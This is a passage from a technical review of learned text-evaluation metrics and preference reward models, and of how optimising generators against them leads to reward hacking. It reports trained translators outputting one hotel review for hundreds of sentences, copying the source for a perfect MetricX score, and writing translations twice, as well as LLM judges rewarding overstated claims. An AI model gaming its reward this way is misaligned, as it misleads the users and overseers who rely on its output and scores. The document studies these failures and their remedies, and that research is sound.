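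The Sudoku experiment comes closest to showing scores rising as outputs become less true but stay fluent. The score was high while correctness fell, and an invalid grid with no repeats in its last row looks normal at a glance. The real-language experiments show this less clearly. The ellipses added no false claims, the two-token summaries contained almost no information, and the repetitive translations weren't fluent. "Conduct the evidence" is grammatical and doesn't convey the source, but few readers would believe it because it reads as nonsense. Pang and colleagues didn't have people rate the truth of any of these outputs. Their work is strong evidence that training amplifies small scorer errors, but only weak evidence that the resulting text is believable.

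The experiments were meant to show that the problem exists, not to estimate how common it is. The systems were small and specialised even for 2022, and in the Sudoku tests the chosen $\beta$ favoured a high score over safety. Of the remedies the paper discusses, the most direct is to collect new human ratings of the generator's latest outputs and retrain the scorer on them. This corrects overrated text as it appears, but it is expensive, especially for translation, where raters must know both languages.

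### Faithfulness scorers that count copying

Scorers meant to detect false text can also rely on misleading patterns, such as the word overlap described in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. Density measures this overlap as the average length of the passages a summary copies from its article. Copied text is usually faithful, but density doesn't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an unfaithful one.

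The study tested FactCC and DAE, two neural networks used to judge whether an article supports a summary, on the output of 16 summarisers. Their scores had correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 with human ratings, but 0.59 and 0.76 with density. Using density alone to pick the more faithful of two summarisers gave the right answer 81% of the time, about as often as using either network.

The networks did much worse on the systems that mattered most, those that people rated as faithful but copied relatively little. Within this group, both networks picked the more faithful system only 38% of the time, worse than chance. A score that works across a wide range of systems can therefore fail to rank the best ones correctly, even if nobody has trained a generator on it.

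To address this, the study trained a new scorer and penalised it for encoding information about density. The new scorer was 85% accurate across all pairs. Within the difficult group it was 59% accurate, which is still not reliable but is well above the 28% for a scorer of the same design without the penalty.

A spurious correlation doesn't always make a generator produce false text. A summariser trained to score well on FactCC or DAE would probably learn to copy more from the source, making its summaries dull but with few invented facts. The harm depends on which feature the score overrates. Rewarding copying is much safer than rewarding exact dates, which the generator may invent.

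### Moderate optimisation and the limits of correlation

Moderate optimisation of an imperfect score often works. Zhang's X-ray summariser and Chang's BLEU-trained models both improved when trained on rewards with obvious flaws. Better scorers also help. According to Gehrmann, rewards that compare meaning led to much less reward hacking than rewards that count shared words.

A scorer that improves text under light optimisation can make it worse under heavy optimisation. Suppose the quality of outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst 1% at the top.

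| Candidates in best-of-N | Chance of a flawed result | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.14 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.77 |
| 500 | 99% | −2.63 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten candidates improves the output a lot, but the gain disappears at a little over 60 candidates, and with 500 the system nearly always returns some of the worst text the generator can write. Across a random sample of outputs, this scorer's rank correlation with true quality would be 0.94. Almost any developer would be happy with that figure, but it doesn't show how many candidates to use.

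*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests these two properties separately on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. A metric is statistically aligned if it correlates with human ratings. It is strategically aligned if its scores fall when someone removes relevant information from a text and don't rise when someone rewrites the text without adding any.

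Scores from language models acting as judges matched human ratings most closely. GPT-5-mini's rank correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.63 on the four datasets that had them, while BLEU's ranged from −0.33 to 0.26. But the judges' scores were easy to manipulate. Rewrites that added no real content raised the score in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the judge.

In one kind of rewrite, another model pushed every claim to its strongest form, turning "a reasonable approach" into "a groundbreaking contribution". Three of the four judges gave these rewrites higher scores on all five peer-review and question-answering datasets, and the fourth did so on four of the five. A generator trained on these judges could plausibly learn to overstate. Simple rephrasing also raised many scores, so smoother writing may account for part of the effect.

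The judges also tended to give higher scores to text written from less information. Xu and colleagues had a model write new versions from limited material, such as a news story's headline and first paragraph. For the medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these versions 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals, and GPT-5-mini scored them 1.01 higher. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for plausible but superficial text. That interpretation may be too harsh for the medical questions, because a capable model can sometimes answer well from the question alone.

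As an alternative, they propose metrics based on mutual information, which measures how much a text reveals about its reference. In their best version, a language model checks whether the text supports each statement in its own reference $y$, then does the same for a reference $y^-$ from an unrelated task. The score is the difference in support:

$$S(x, y, y^-) = T(x, y) - T(x, y^-)$$

Here $x$ is the text being scored and $T$ is the measure of support. Vague or generic text supports both references about equally, so it gains little. None of the 30 manipulations raised this score. Twenty of them had fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 when it acted as a judge, but none fooled it when it did the checking for this metric, so the protection comes from the design of the score, not from a stronger model.

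The new metric agrees less well with people than the judges do, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.47. In theory, rewriting a text without extra information can't increase its mutual information with the reference. If a metric's average estimate of that mutual information is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, such a rewrite can raise the average score by at most $2\varepsilon$. But this doesn't ensure that a false statement loses points. Consistently swapping "yes" and "no" would preserve all the information in a text and make it false.

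The manipulations were also fixed in advance, whereas training a generator produces many variations and reinforces those that score well. Xu and colleagues recommend testing metrics against an opponent that searches for ways to raise the score, but they haven't yet done so or trained a generator on their own metric.

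## Learned metrics in machine translation, since 2020

Around 2020, translation researchers began moving from BLEU to learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings. Their scores match human judgments much better than counts of matching words do, partly because they can give a good paraphrase a high score. Developers soon used these metrics as training rewards and to choose among candidate translations. Some translations improved, but others contained wrong dates, and one system learned to produce the same hotel review for hundreds of unrelated sentences.

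### How human ratings become a metric

BLEURT compares a translation $y$ with a human reference $y^*$. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, built it on BERT, which turns the pair of sentences into a vector $v(y^*, y)$. One further layer, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, converts the vector into a predicted rating:

$$\hat q = w^\top v(y^*, y) + b$$

Training adjusts the layer and BERT itself to minimise the squared difference between the predicted ratings and the human ratings $q$ over $N$ examples:

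$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(q_n - \hat q_n\big)^2$$

Human ratings were scarce. The training set for one test, on translations from 2017, had only 5,360. Sellam and colleagues therefore first trained BLEURT, a neural network, on 6.5 million artificial pairs, which they made from Wikipedia sentences by replacing words, dropping words, or translating a sentence into another language and back. The network learned to predict signals that can be computed without human raters, such as BLEU, ROUGE and a classifier's estimate of whether one sentence contradicts the other. On the 2017 translations, BLEURT's scores had an average correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for BLEU on single sentences.

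The squared error also gives little weight to rare mistakes. If the rated systems seldom got a year wrong, ignoring years barely increases a network's training error, and its scores still correlate well with human ratings.

COMET, a metric from the translation company Unbabel, uses the source sentence as well as the reference to score a translation. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes a multilingual encoder that turns the source, translation and reference into one vector each, and a second network that predicts the score from them. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes versions trained on three kinds of human judgment: direct assessments, which are overall scores for a translation; edit rates, which measure how much a person had to change to correct it; and MQM, in which annotators mark individual errors and how serious they are.

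Google's MetricX follows the MQM scale. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). Google built it on mT5, a language model that covers 101 languages, and trained it to work with or without a reference translation.

Quality estimation scores a translation using only the source text, without a reference translation. This is a large practical advantage when the score serves as a reward, because training can use any sentence in any language, even one that nobody has translated. But the score then depends entirely on how well the network handles both languages.

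### Choosing the most typical translation

A quality estimation score can pick the best of $N$ candidates directly. A metric such as BLEURT needs a reference, which doesn't exist when someone wants a new text translated. Minimum Bayes risk decoding gets around this by using the candidates as references for one another. The system draws a set $S$ of translations of the source $x$, scores each one against all of them, and returns the one with the highest average:

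$$\hat y = \arg\max_{h \in S} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{h' \in S} u(x, h, h')$$

Here $u$ is the metric, $h$ is the candidate, and $h'$ is each possible reference in turn. The "risk" is the expected loss from choosing $h$ when the true translation might be any of the others, so a high average score means a low risk.

This method should filter out isolated mistakes. If 90 of 100 candidates contain "1970" and one contains "1980", the one with "1980" loses points for conflicting with the 90. But if the metric deducts little for a wrong year, slightly better wording elsewhere in the sentence can make up for the loss.

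In 2022, Markus Freitag and colleagues found that human judges preferred translations chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEURT to those from beam search. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) cites this result and adds that the translation model has to be strong enough.

### Lower BLEU and better coverage

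Early results from training on a learned metric were also encouraging. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, wanted to know whether a BLEURT reward would improve translations or only teach the generator to exploit BERT with meaningless text. They started with likelihood-trained systems that translated into English. For each source sentence, the system produced ten candidates, and BLEURT identified the best, $y^+$, and the worst, $y^-$. Training then minimised

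$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m - s_\theta(y^+) + s_\theta(y^-)\big)$$

where $s_\theta$ is the generator's own score for a candidate and $m$ is the lead that the best should have over the worst. Once it has that lead, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

| Source language | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 → 28.94 | 0.167 → 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 → 34.17 | 0.069 → 0.077 |
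| Russian | 34.20 → 33.07 | 0.086 → 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 → 20.75 | 0.154 → 0.202 |

Shu and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare translations from before and after the BLEURT training, using 50 for each of German, Russian and Japanese. Three workers judged each pair. The new translations won 23% of comparisons and lost 17% on coverage (how much of the original content survives), and won 24% and lost 22% on adequacy (whether the meaning is right). On fluency, they won 21% and lost 21%. The Japanese results were close on every criterion, even though that system's BLEU score had fallen sharply, by eight points.

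These figures are better evidence that BLEURT training did no great harm than that it brought a real improvement. The coverage result was about 34 wins and 26 losses, a gap that chance could easily produce. A system trained on a smoothed form of BLEU did at least as well against the same starting point, winning 26% of adequacy comparisons and losing 16%. The workers also judged translations mainly against the reference, since they didn't have to know the source language.

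Shu and colleagues then read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They considered 25 better than before and 5 worse. In one, "modern scientific breakthroughs" had become "the latest scientific breakthroughs", which was closer to the "recent" achievements in the reference. They also noticed that changing only a rare surname in a constructed example altered the BLEURT score considerably, although the two translations were about equally good.

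### Wrong years and misspelt names

Amrhein and Sennrich looked for such weaknesses in COMET by using minimum Bayes risk decoding to translate between English and German. They sampled 100 candidate translations for each of about 1,000 news sentences in each direction, then used different metrics to choose from the same candidates. Any difference in the chosen translations therefore came from the metric.

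In one German sentence, a musician named Green left a band in 1970, three years after it was founded. The overlap metric chrF++, which compares runs of characters and words, selected a translation with the right year, but COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In another case, the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, became "Tebboene".

A script flagged numbers that didn't match the source. Amrhein and Sennrich then checked these by hand, because some mismatches are correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm".

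| Metric used to choose the translation | Genuine errors among numbers |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, trained on direct assessments | 7.2% |
| COMET, trained on MQM | 16.6% |

The MQM version did by far the worst, even though it was trained on a more detailed kind of human evaluation. Results for people's names were more mixed. On an F1 measure of how well names matched the reference, translations into German scored 62.5 when BLEU chose them and 54.2 when the direct-assessment version of COMET did. Translations into English scored about 65 with either of those metrics and 58 with the MQM version.

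To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich altered one detail at a time in a good translation and measured how far its average COMET score fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111. A wrong number therefore lowers the score by about a third of the typical gap between two human translations, so a better-phrased sentence with a wrong year can easily score higher. The imbalance remained when they used human references instead of sampled ones, with average drops of 0.068 for numbers and 0.360 for nouns.

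COMET can also score good translations too low. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes that sharply lowered a metric's score. Changing "a large pot" to "a large casserole" lowered COMET's score by 2.4 standard deviations, but human ratings by only about 1. When a system is optimised for COMET, underrating good translations like this does much less damage than penalising wrong numbers too lightly.

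Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET after adding about 61,000 examples with deliberately damaged numbers and names, and with lowered ratings, to its 640,000 training examples. With the largest rating penalty they tried, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of error but still deducted too little for a single changed digit. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers in very similar ways, which may be hard to undo with later training.

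Of the translation experiments, Amrhein and Sennrich's fits the claim best. The translations COMET chose can read well and still contain the wrong year, and the metrics chose from the same pool of candidates, which isolates the metric's effect. Beam search also got more numbers right than either version of COMET, partly because the candidates came from random sampling, which makes more mistakes than beam search. Amrhein and Sennrich didn't vary the number of candidates, so their results don't show whether errors increase with stronger optimisation. They also didn't ask people to rate the chosen translations as a whole, so COMET's choices could be better overall and still contain more wrong numbers.

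### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

Training on a learned metric can do far more damage than choosing with it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, took likelihood-trained translation systems and continued with minimum risk training, using a different metric as the reward each time. For English to German, they tested each system at the point where its reward metric was highest:

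| Reward | Change in its own score | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, with reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, with source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |

UniTE is another learned metric. COMET can fall by more than 100% because its scores can be negative.

For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the BLEURT-trained system produced an identical German review praising a hotel's location and staff instead of a translation. For another 386, it produced a version that differed only in one capital letter. Together these made up 36% of its output. BLEURT gave the review high scores against any reference, including 0.87 against "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

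Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation and trace it partly to the data. The English-German training text contained many hotel reviews, so the system could produce one easily. They think BLEURT's training data, which comes from similar sources, may explain why it scored the review highly. With another metric, BARTScore, the universal translation was "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

The hotel review is more believable than the word "Mallorca" repeated over and over, but it isn't quite fluent. It contains the made-up word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful", and says nearly everything twice. A reader who expected a news story would notice the error at once. The experiment is very strong evidence of over-optimisation, but somewhat weaker evidence that it produces convincing false text.

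Shu's encouraging results are compatible with the collapse Yan and colleagues found, because Shu translated only into English and the collapse occurred in translation out of English. When Yan and colleagues translated into English, BLEURT training stayed stable and the COMET and UniTE scores rose too. However, Pang and colleagues had found that BLEURT training made long passages repetitive even in translation into English.

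Training on COMET or UniTE was steadier, but may still have done harm. BLEU fell by 15% to 39%, which could reflect freer wording, as in Shu's experiment, or real mistakes. COMET and UniTE use the same underlying language model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the translations improved. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that metrics may share defects that this method can't expose, and they didn't ask people to judge the output. Training times also differed greatly, with COMET's score peaking after 550 steps and BLEURT's improving until step 5,750.

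To prevent the collapse, Yan and colleagues mixed the word-level likelihood loss back into training, much as Paulus and colleagues had done for summaries. A system that always outputs a hotel review gives the words of the human translation very low probability, so its likelihood loss is large. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on minimum risk training and the rest on the likelihood loss, BLEU held steady and the learned metrics rose. Training on BLEURT alone and stopping before the collapse raised the learned metrics more, but BLEU fell.

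Combining metrics also worked, since an output then has to score well on both. With BLEURT and COMET together, the universal translations disappeared and the COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5%. The entropy of the outputs, which measures how varied they are, had been 6.58 bits under BLEURT alone, equivalent to using fewer than 100 sentences equally often. With both metrics it returned to 11.55 bits, equivalent to about 3,000 sentences.

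But adding scores together can let one outweigh another. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small language models to translate English into easy Japanese, rewarding them with BLEURT plus a readability score. The readability score varied more between outputs, so it dominated training. One Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. It paraphrased an English sentence in English and scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability.

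Their remedy puts each reward on the same scale before adding them. For an output $y$ in a group of outputs for the same source, the training signal becomes

$$A(y) = \sum_{i} \frac{r_i(y) - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

where $r_i$ is one of the rewards and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. For the Llama model, ordinary training had raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60. With separate scaling, readability rose to 0.69 and BLEURT to 0.66. Another language model acting as judge preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary training.

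### Metrics that grade their own choices

Once a metric has shaped a system, its score is no longer an independent measure of that system. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for using the same or related metrics both to tune a system and to evaluate it. To measure how much this distorts scores, they sampled 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from Unbabel, and used a metric to choose one. For comparison, the same model also translated greedily, always taking the most probable next token.

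| How the system chose | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, without a metric | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| With COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| With BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Each learned metric's score rose when that metric was used to choose the translations, while the other's fell slightly. A gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people preferred the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule probably overstates the benefit when COMET is used to choose the translations. COMET and an overlap metric still moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, and the disagreement came from the rest.

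Learned metrics often share training data and underlying models, so choosing translations with one can inflate another's scores, which weakens the usual precaution of evaluating with a different metric. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75, and choosing with BLEURT inflated COMET scores too, though less than choosing with COMET did. The inflation was clear from how the scores of individual sentences related to each other, even though the average COMET score fell slightly. Language models used as judges had the same problem. Choosing Chinese-to-English translations with one such judge, Prometheus 2, raised its own rating from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

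Interference was milder when metrics were used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 sentence pairs chosen from 10 million. Each metric tended to give its highest scores to models trained on data selected with that metric or a closely related one. But most metrics, including BLEU, scored models trained on selected data higher than a model trained on a random sample.

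At the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), human judges' ratings provide a check on automatic metrics. In 2024 Unbabel entered a larger Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its translations. According to Pombal and colleagues, it ranked first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not always rank it first. For English to Chinese, for example, they rated GPT-4 best. The organisers' preliminary ranking overestimated Tower-v2 even though it used related metrics, MetricX and a quality estimation version of COMET, rather than the version that Tower-v2 used.

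The WMT result is good evidence that scores were inflated, but not that using COMET to choose translations made Tower's output worse, since a system can improve and still rank too high. Showing that the output got worse would require human ratings of the same model's translations with and without the COMET step.

Switching metrics didn't solve the ranking problem. Pombal and colleagues compared Tower with the strongest other systems and measured each metric's agreement with the human rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET scored 0.68, MetricX 0.65 and the overlap metric chrF 0.46. Their own correction, MintAdjust, is trained on translations that COMET hadn't influenced. It predicts COMET scores from several other metrics and replaces the inflated scores with these predictions. MintAdjust also scored 0.68, only 0.007 above COMET. Using a different set of metrics produced larger gains,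 but scores alone couldn't fully replace human judges.

### MetricX as a reward in 2026

Languages with few human translations could benefit most from quality estimation, because it allows training on untranslated text alone. Liu and colleagues tried this kind of training with MetricX in March 2026 and found gaps that word-matching would have exposed immediately.

The analysis began with four flawed outputs for an English sentence that was to be translated into Chinese. The sentence said that USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee shared the goal of making sport as safe as possible.

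| Output | MetricX score (0 is best) |
|---|---|
| Chinese, with an added clause about athletes not having to worry about safety | −2.05 |
| Korean instead of Chinese | −2.36 |
| An inaccurate Chinese translation, written out twice | −2.91 |
| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |

The translation with the invented clause scored best, but it is also the most likely to mislead a Chinese reader, who would immediately notice Korean or English. According to another source sentence, the doorbell company Ring began when its founder couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. In the flawed Chinese translation, the company's main business at first was using doorbells to attract customers. MetricX gave this translation −3.70, a mild penalty on a scale that goes down to −25.

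When Liu and colleagues trained the multilingual model LLaMAX on MetricX alone, it learned to repeat the source sentence without translating it, which was an easier exploit than inventing content. MetricX gives such copies a perfect score. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. A much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can accept a reference after the translation, so the second copy served as a perfectly matching reference.

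These failures are severe but obvious. The more dangerous ones become more profitable once something blocks the easy exploits. Liu and colleagues therefore added two checks to the reward. A language identifier gives the minimum score to any output in the wrong language, after a second program has masked passages that switch languages. A word-alignment check then looks for content that the translation has added or left out. It uses an embedding model, which represents words by their meaning in context, to match words in the source with words in the translation. If the source has $m$ words, the translation has $n$ and $a$ pairs match, the alignment score is the harmonic mean of $a/n$ and $a/m$:

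$$F(x, y) = \frac{2a}{m + n}$$

This has the same form as ROUGE-1, but it matches meanings between two languages instead of identical words in one. The full reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ r_{\text{MetricX}}(x,y) + 20\,F(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a source sentence and its translation each have 20 words, all of which match. The alignment part is then worth 20 points. Adding an invented clause of eight words lowers $F$ to $40/48$ and the alignment part by 3.3 points, which is more than the range of MetricX scores among the four flawed outputs. The check penalises a wrong year much less. The score drops by one point if "1980" fails to match "1970", and stays the same if the embedding model treats the two as similar enough.

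Liu and colleagues tested the checks separately on LLaMAX. Used alone, the language check cut the share of outputs in the wrong language to 3.96% and raised xCOMET, a learned metric, but BLEU fell from 15.73 to 12.38 on one group of language pairs and from 18.81 to 13.71 on the other. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-translation, meaning added content. This is plausible, but the average output was slightly shorter than before training (79 tokens, down from 83), so length alone doesn't show that the model had begun to add more. Adding the alignment check cut the average to 65 tokens, close to the reference translations' 62, and raised BLEU above its starting level, to 18.11 and 20.87.

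Across 1,414 translation directions, the full reward raised LLaMAX's average BLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations with access to human references, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Native speakers agreed in the two directions where Liu and colleagues asked them. They preferred the trained model in 42% of comparisons from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and considered it worse in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The speakers judged overall quality and didn't count false details.

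Liu and colleagues tried six weights for the alignment score and chose 20. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but made the MetricX and xCOMET scores slightly worse. They relied on BLEU because the training had optimised a learned metric, which might have inflated the MetricX and xCOMET scores.

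## Reward models trained on human preferences, since 2020

COMET and MetricX learned mainly from ratings of individual translations. For summaries and open-ended answers, developers more often show people two outputs for the same input, ask which is better and train a reward model to predict the choice. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method on summaries in 2020. People preferred the moderately optimised summaries to human-written ones, but much heavier optimisation made the summaries almost unreadable.

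### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for an output $y$ to an input $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers with people's choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

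If $y^+$ is the output a person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected, training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the reward model gives two summaries scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference of 1 means the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first and 1.31 if they choose the second, and the update to the scores is 2.7 times as strong in the second case.

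The loss used to train a reward model on human preferences depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to every score for the same input leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore reflects which answer people preferred, not whether either is true. If both answers in a pair are false, the preferred one still counts as the good example.

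### Moderate optimisation made summaries more accurate

Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had included short summaries. Paid labellers made about 65,000 comparisons of summaries written by people and by various models. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

The labellers' instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, with accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. In one difficult case, a woman worried that she might cry while shopping for a wedding dress. One summary wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but covered only one of her worries. Four of seven labellers chose the inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this case to show how accuracy can conflict with coverage, so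 it doesn't show how often that happens. But a reward model trained on such choices will sometimes score a fuller summary containing an invented detail above a less complete but accurate one.

After likelihood training, the summarisers were trained to increase the reward model's score, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05. Labellers preferred the summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large with likelihood training alone, and about 65% for a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, after correcting for its longer summaries.

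Labellers also rated accuracy from 1 to 7, and could give at most 5 to a summary that contained something the post didn't. The feedback-trained summarisers beat the likelihood-trained ones on accuracy, coverage and coherence, with the largest gain in coverage. This is strong evidence that moderate optimisation of a reward model can make text more faithful, because it compares summarisers before and after the optimisation and people judged accuracy directly.

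The reward models could also detect some errors that word counts miss. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller reward model scored the original higher in 93% of cases and the larger one in 97%. ROUGE-1 can't detect a reversal that keeps the same words.

The reward model could still fail to penalise smaller errors. One summary described a friend smashing the writer's phone, but ended with the loss of "a good friend". When a labeller corrected "friend" to "phone", the score fell by 0.64. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies a 65% probability that people would prefer the uncorrected version. At the penalised optimum with $\beta = 0.05$, this modest preference would multiply the odds of the wrong version over the right one by $e^{0.64/0.05}$, or about 360,000. Actual training may stop well short of that optimum.

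### Heavy optimisation made them unreadable

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far summarisers could be optimised against a reward model by training them against an earlier one with different KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labellers' preference for the machine's summaries over the human ones rose, then fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with summaries people liked less.

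The paper's appendix shows samples from a version with a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 to 18 for the main summarisers. One begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the others follow the same template, in which somebody stubbornly does something despite an attempted compromise, two areas of life suffer, and the writer begs for help. The samples keep the rough gist of the posts but are clearly not fluent.

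Some over-optimised summaries also appear to be false. In one example, the human summary describes a girlfriend as secretive on social networks, while the over-optimised version describes her as snooping. But a reader would distrust these summaries at a glance, so they are much better evidence of over-optimisation than of believable falsehoods.

The pleas for help probably reflect the data, since about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and people who write such posts often want advice. In another test, the researchers took summaries of embarrassing stories from a forum where people don't ask for advice and appended "What should I do?" The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher in about 66% of cases, and the larger one in about 25%. Because the added question is fluent but unfaithful, a summariser could learn to include it under much milder optimisation, and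 its output would still look normal.

### ROUGE peaked sooner and lower

Stiennon and colleagues also compared the reward models with ROUGE by using each to choose from up to 2,048 summaries generated by the same likelihood-trained model. The summaries chosen by ROUGE reached their peak quality with fewer candidates than those chosen by any of the reward models, and that peak was much lower.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summarisers improved. The table shows how often each method agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries from the same model was better.

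| Summaries compared | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Choosing the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, likelihood-trained | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B, likelihood-trained | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B, feedback-trained | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |

On the best model's summaries, ROUGE did no better than chance at predicting which summary labellers preferred, and worse than choosing the longer one. Labellers also agreed with each other less on these summaries, so part of ROUGE's drop in accuracy may be because the summaries had become harder to tell apart. The reward model's accuracy also fell, by about seven or eight percentage points, but it still predicted a labeller's preference as well as another labeller did.

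The reward models improved slowly as their size and the amount of training data grew. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out data by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If each doubling of the data kept adding 1.1 points, a gain of five points would take about 23 times as many comparisons.

### Measuring the peak with a stand-in for people

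Tracing the rise and fall precisely would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They optimised a generator against each proxy and used the gold model's score as the measure of real quality.

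They expressed the amount of optimisation as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. For best-of-N, the divergence follows directly from $N$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives $d = 1.2$ for 10 candidates, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Two formulas, one for each method of optimisation, fitted the average gold score well:

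$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it (this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty). Each method has its own values. The gold score starts at zero in both formulas, and setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

$$d_{\text{best-of-N}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{RL}} = e^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

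With best-of-N, quality falls back to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, this happens at $e$ times the distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-N peaks at about 150 candidates and returns to the starting level at about 24 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the formula much more convincing than one fitted after all the results were known.

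With larger proxies, the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ worked for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.8 to 3.1.

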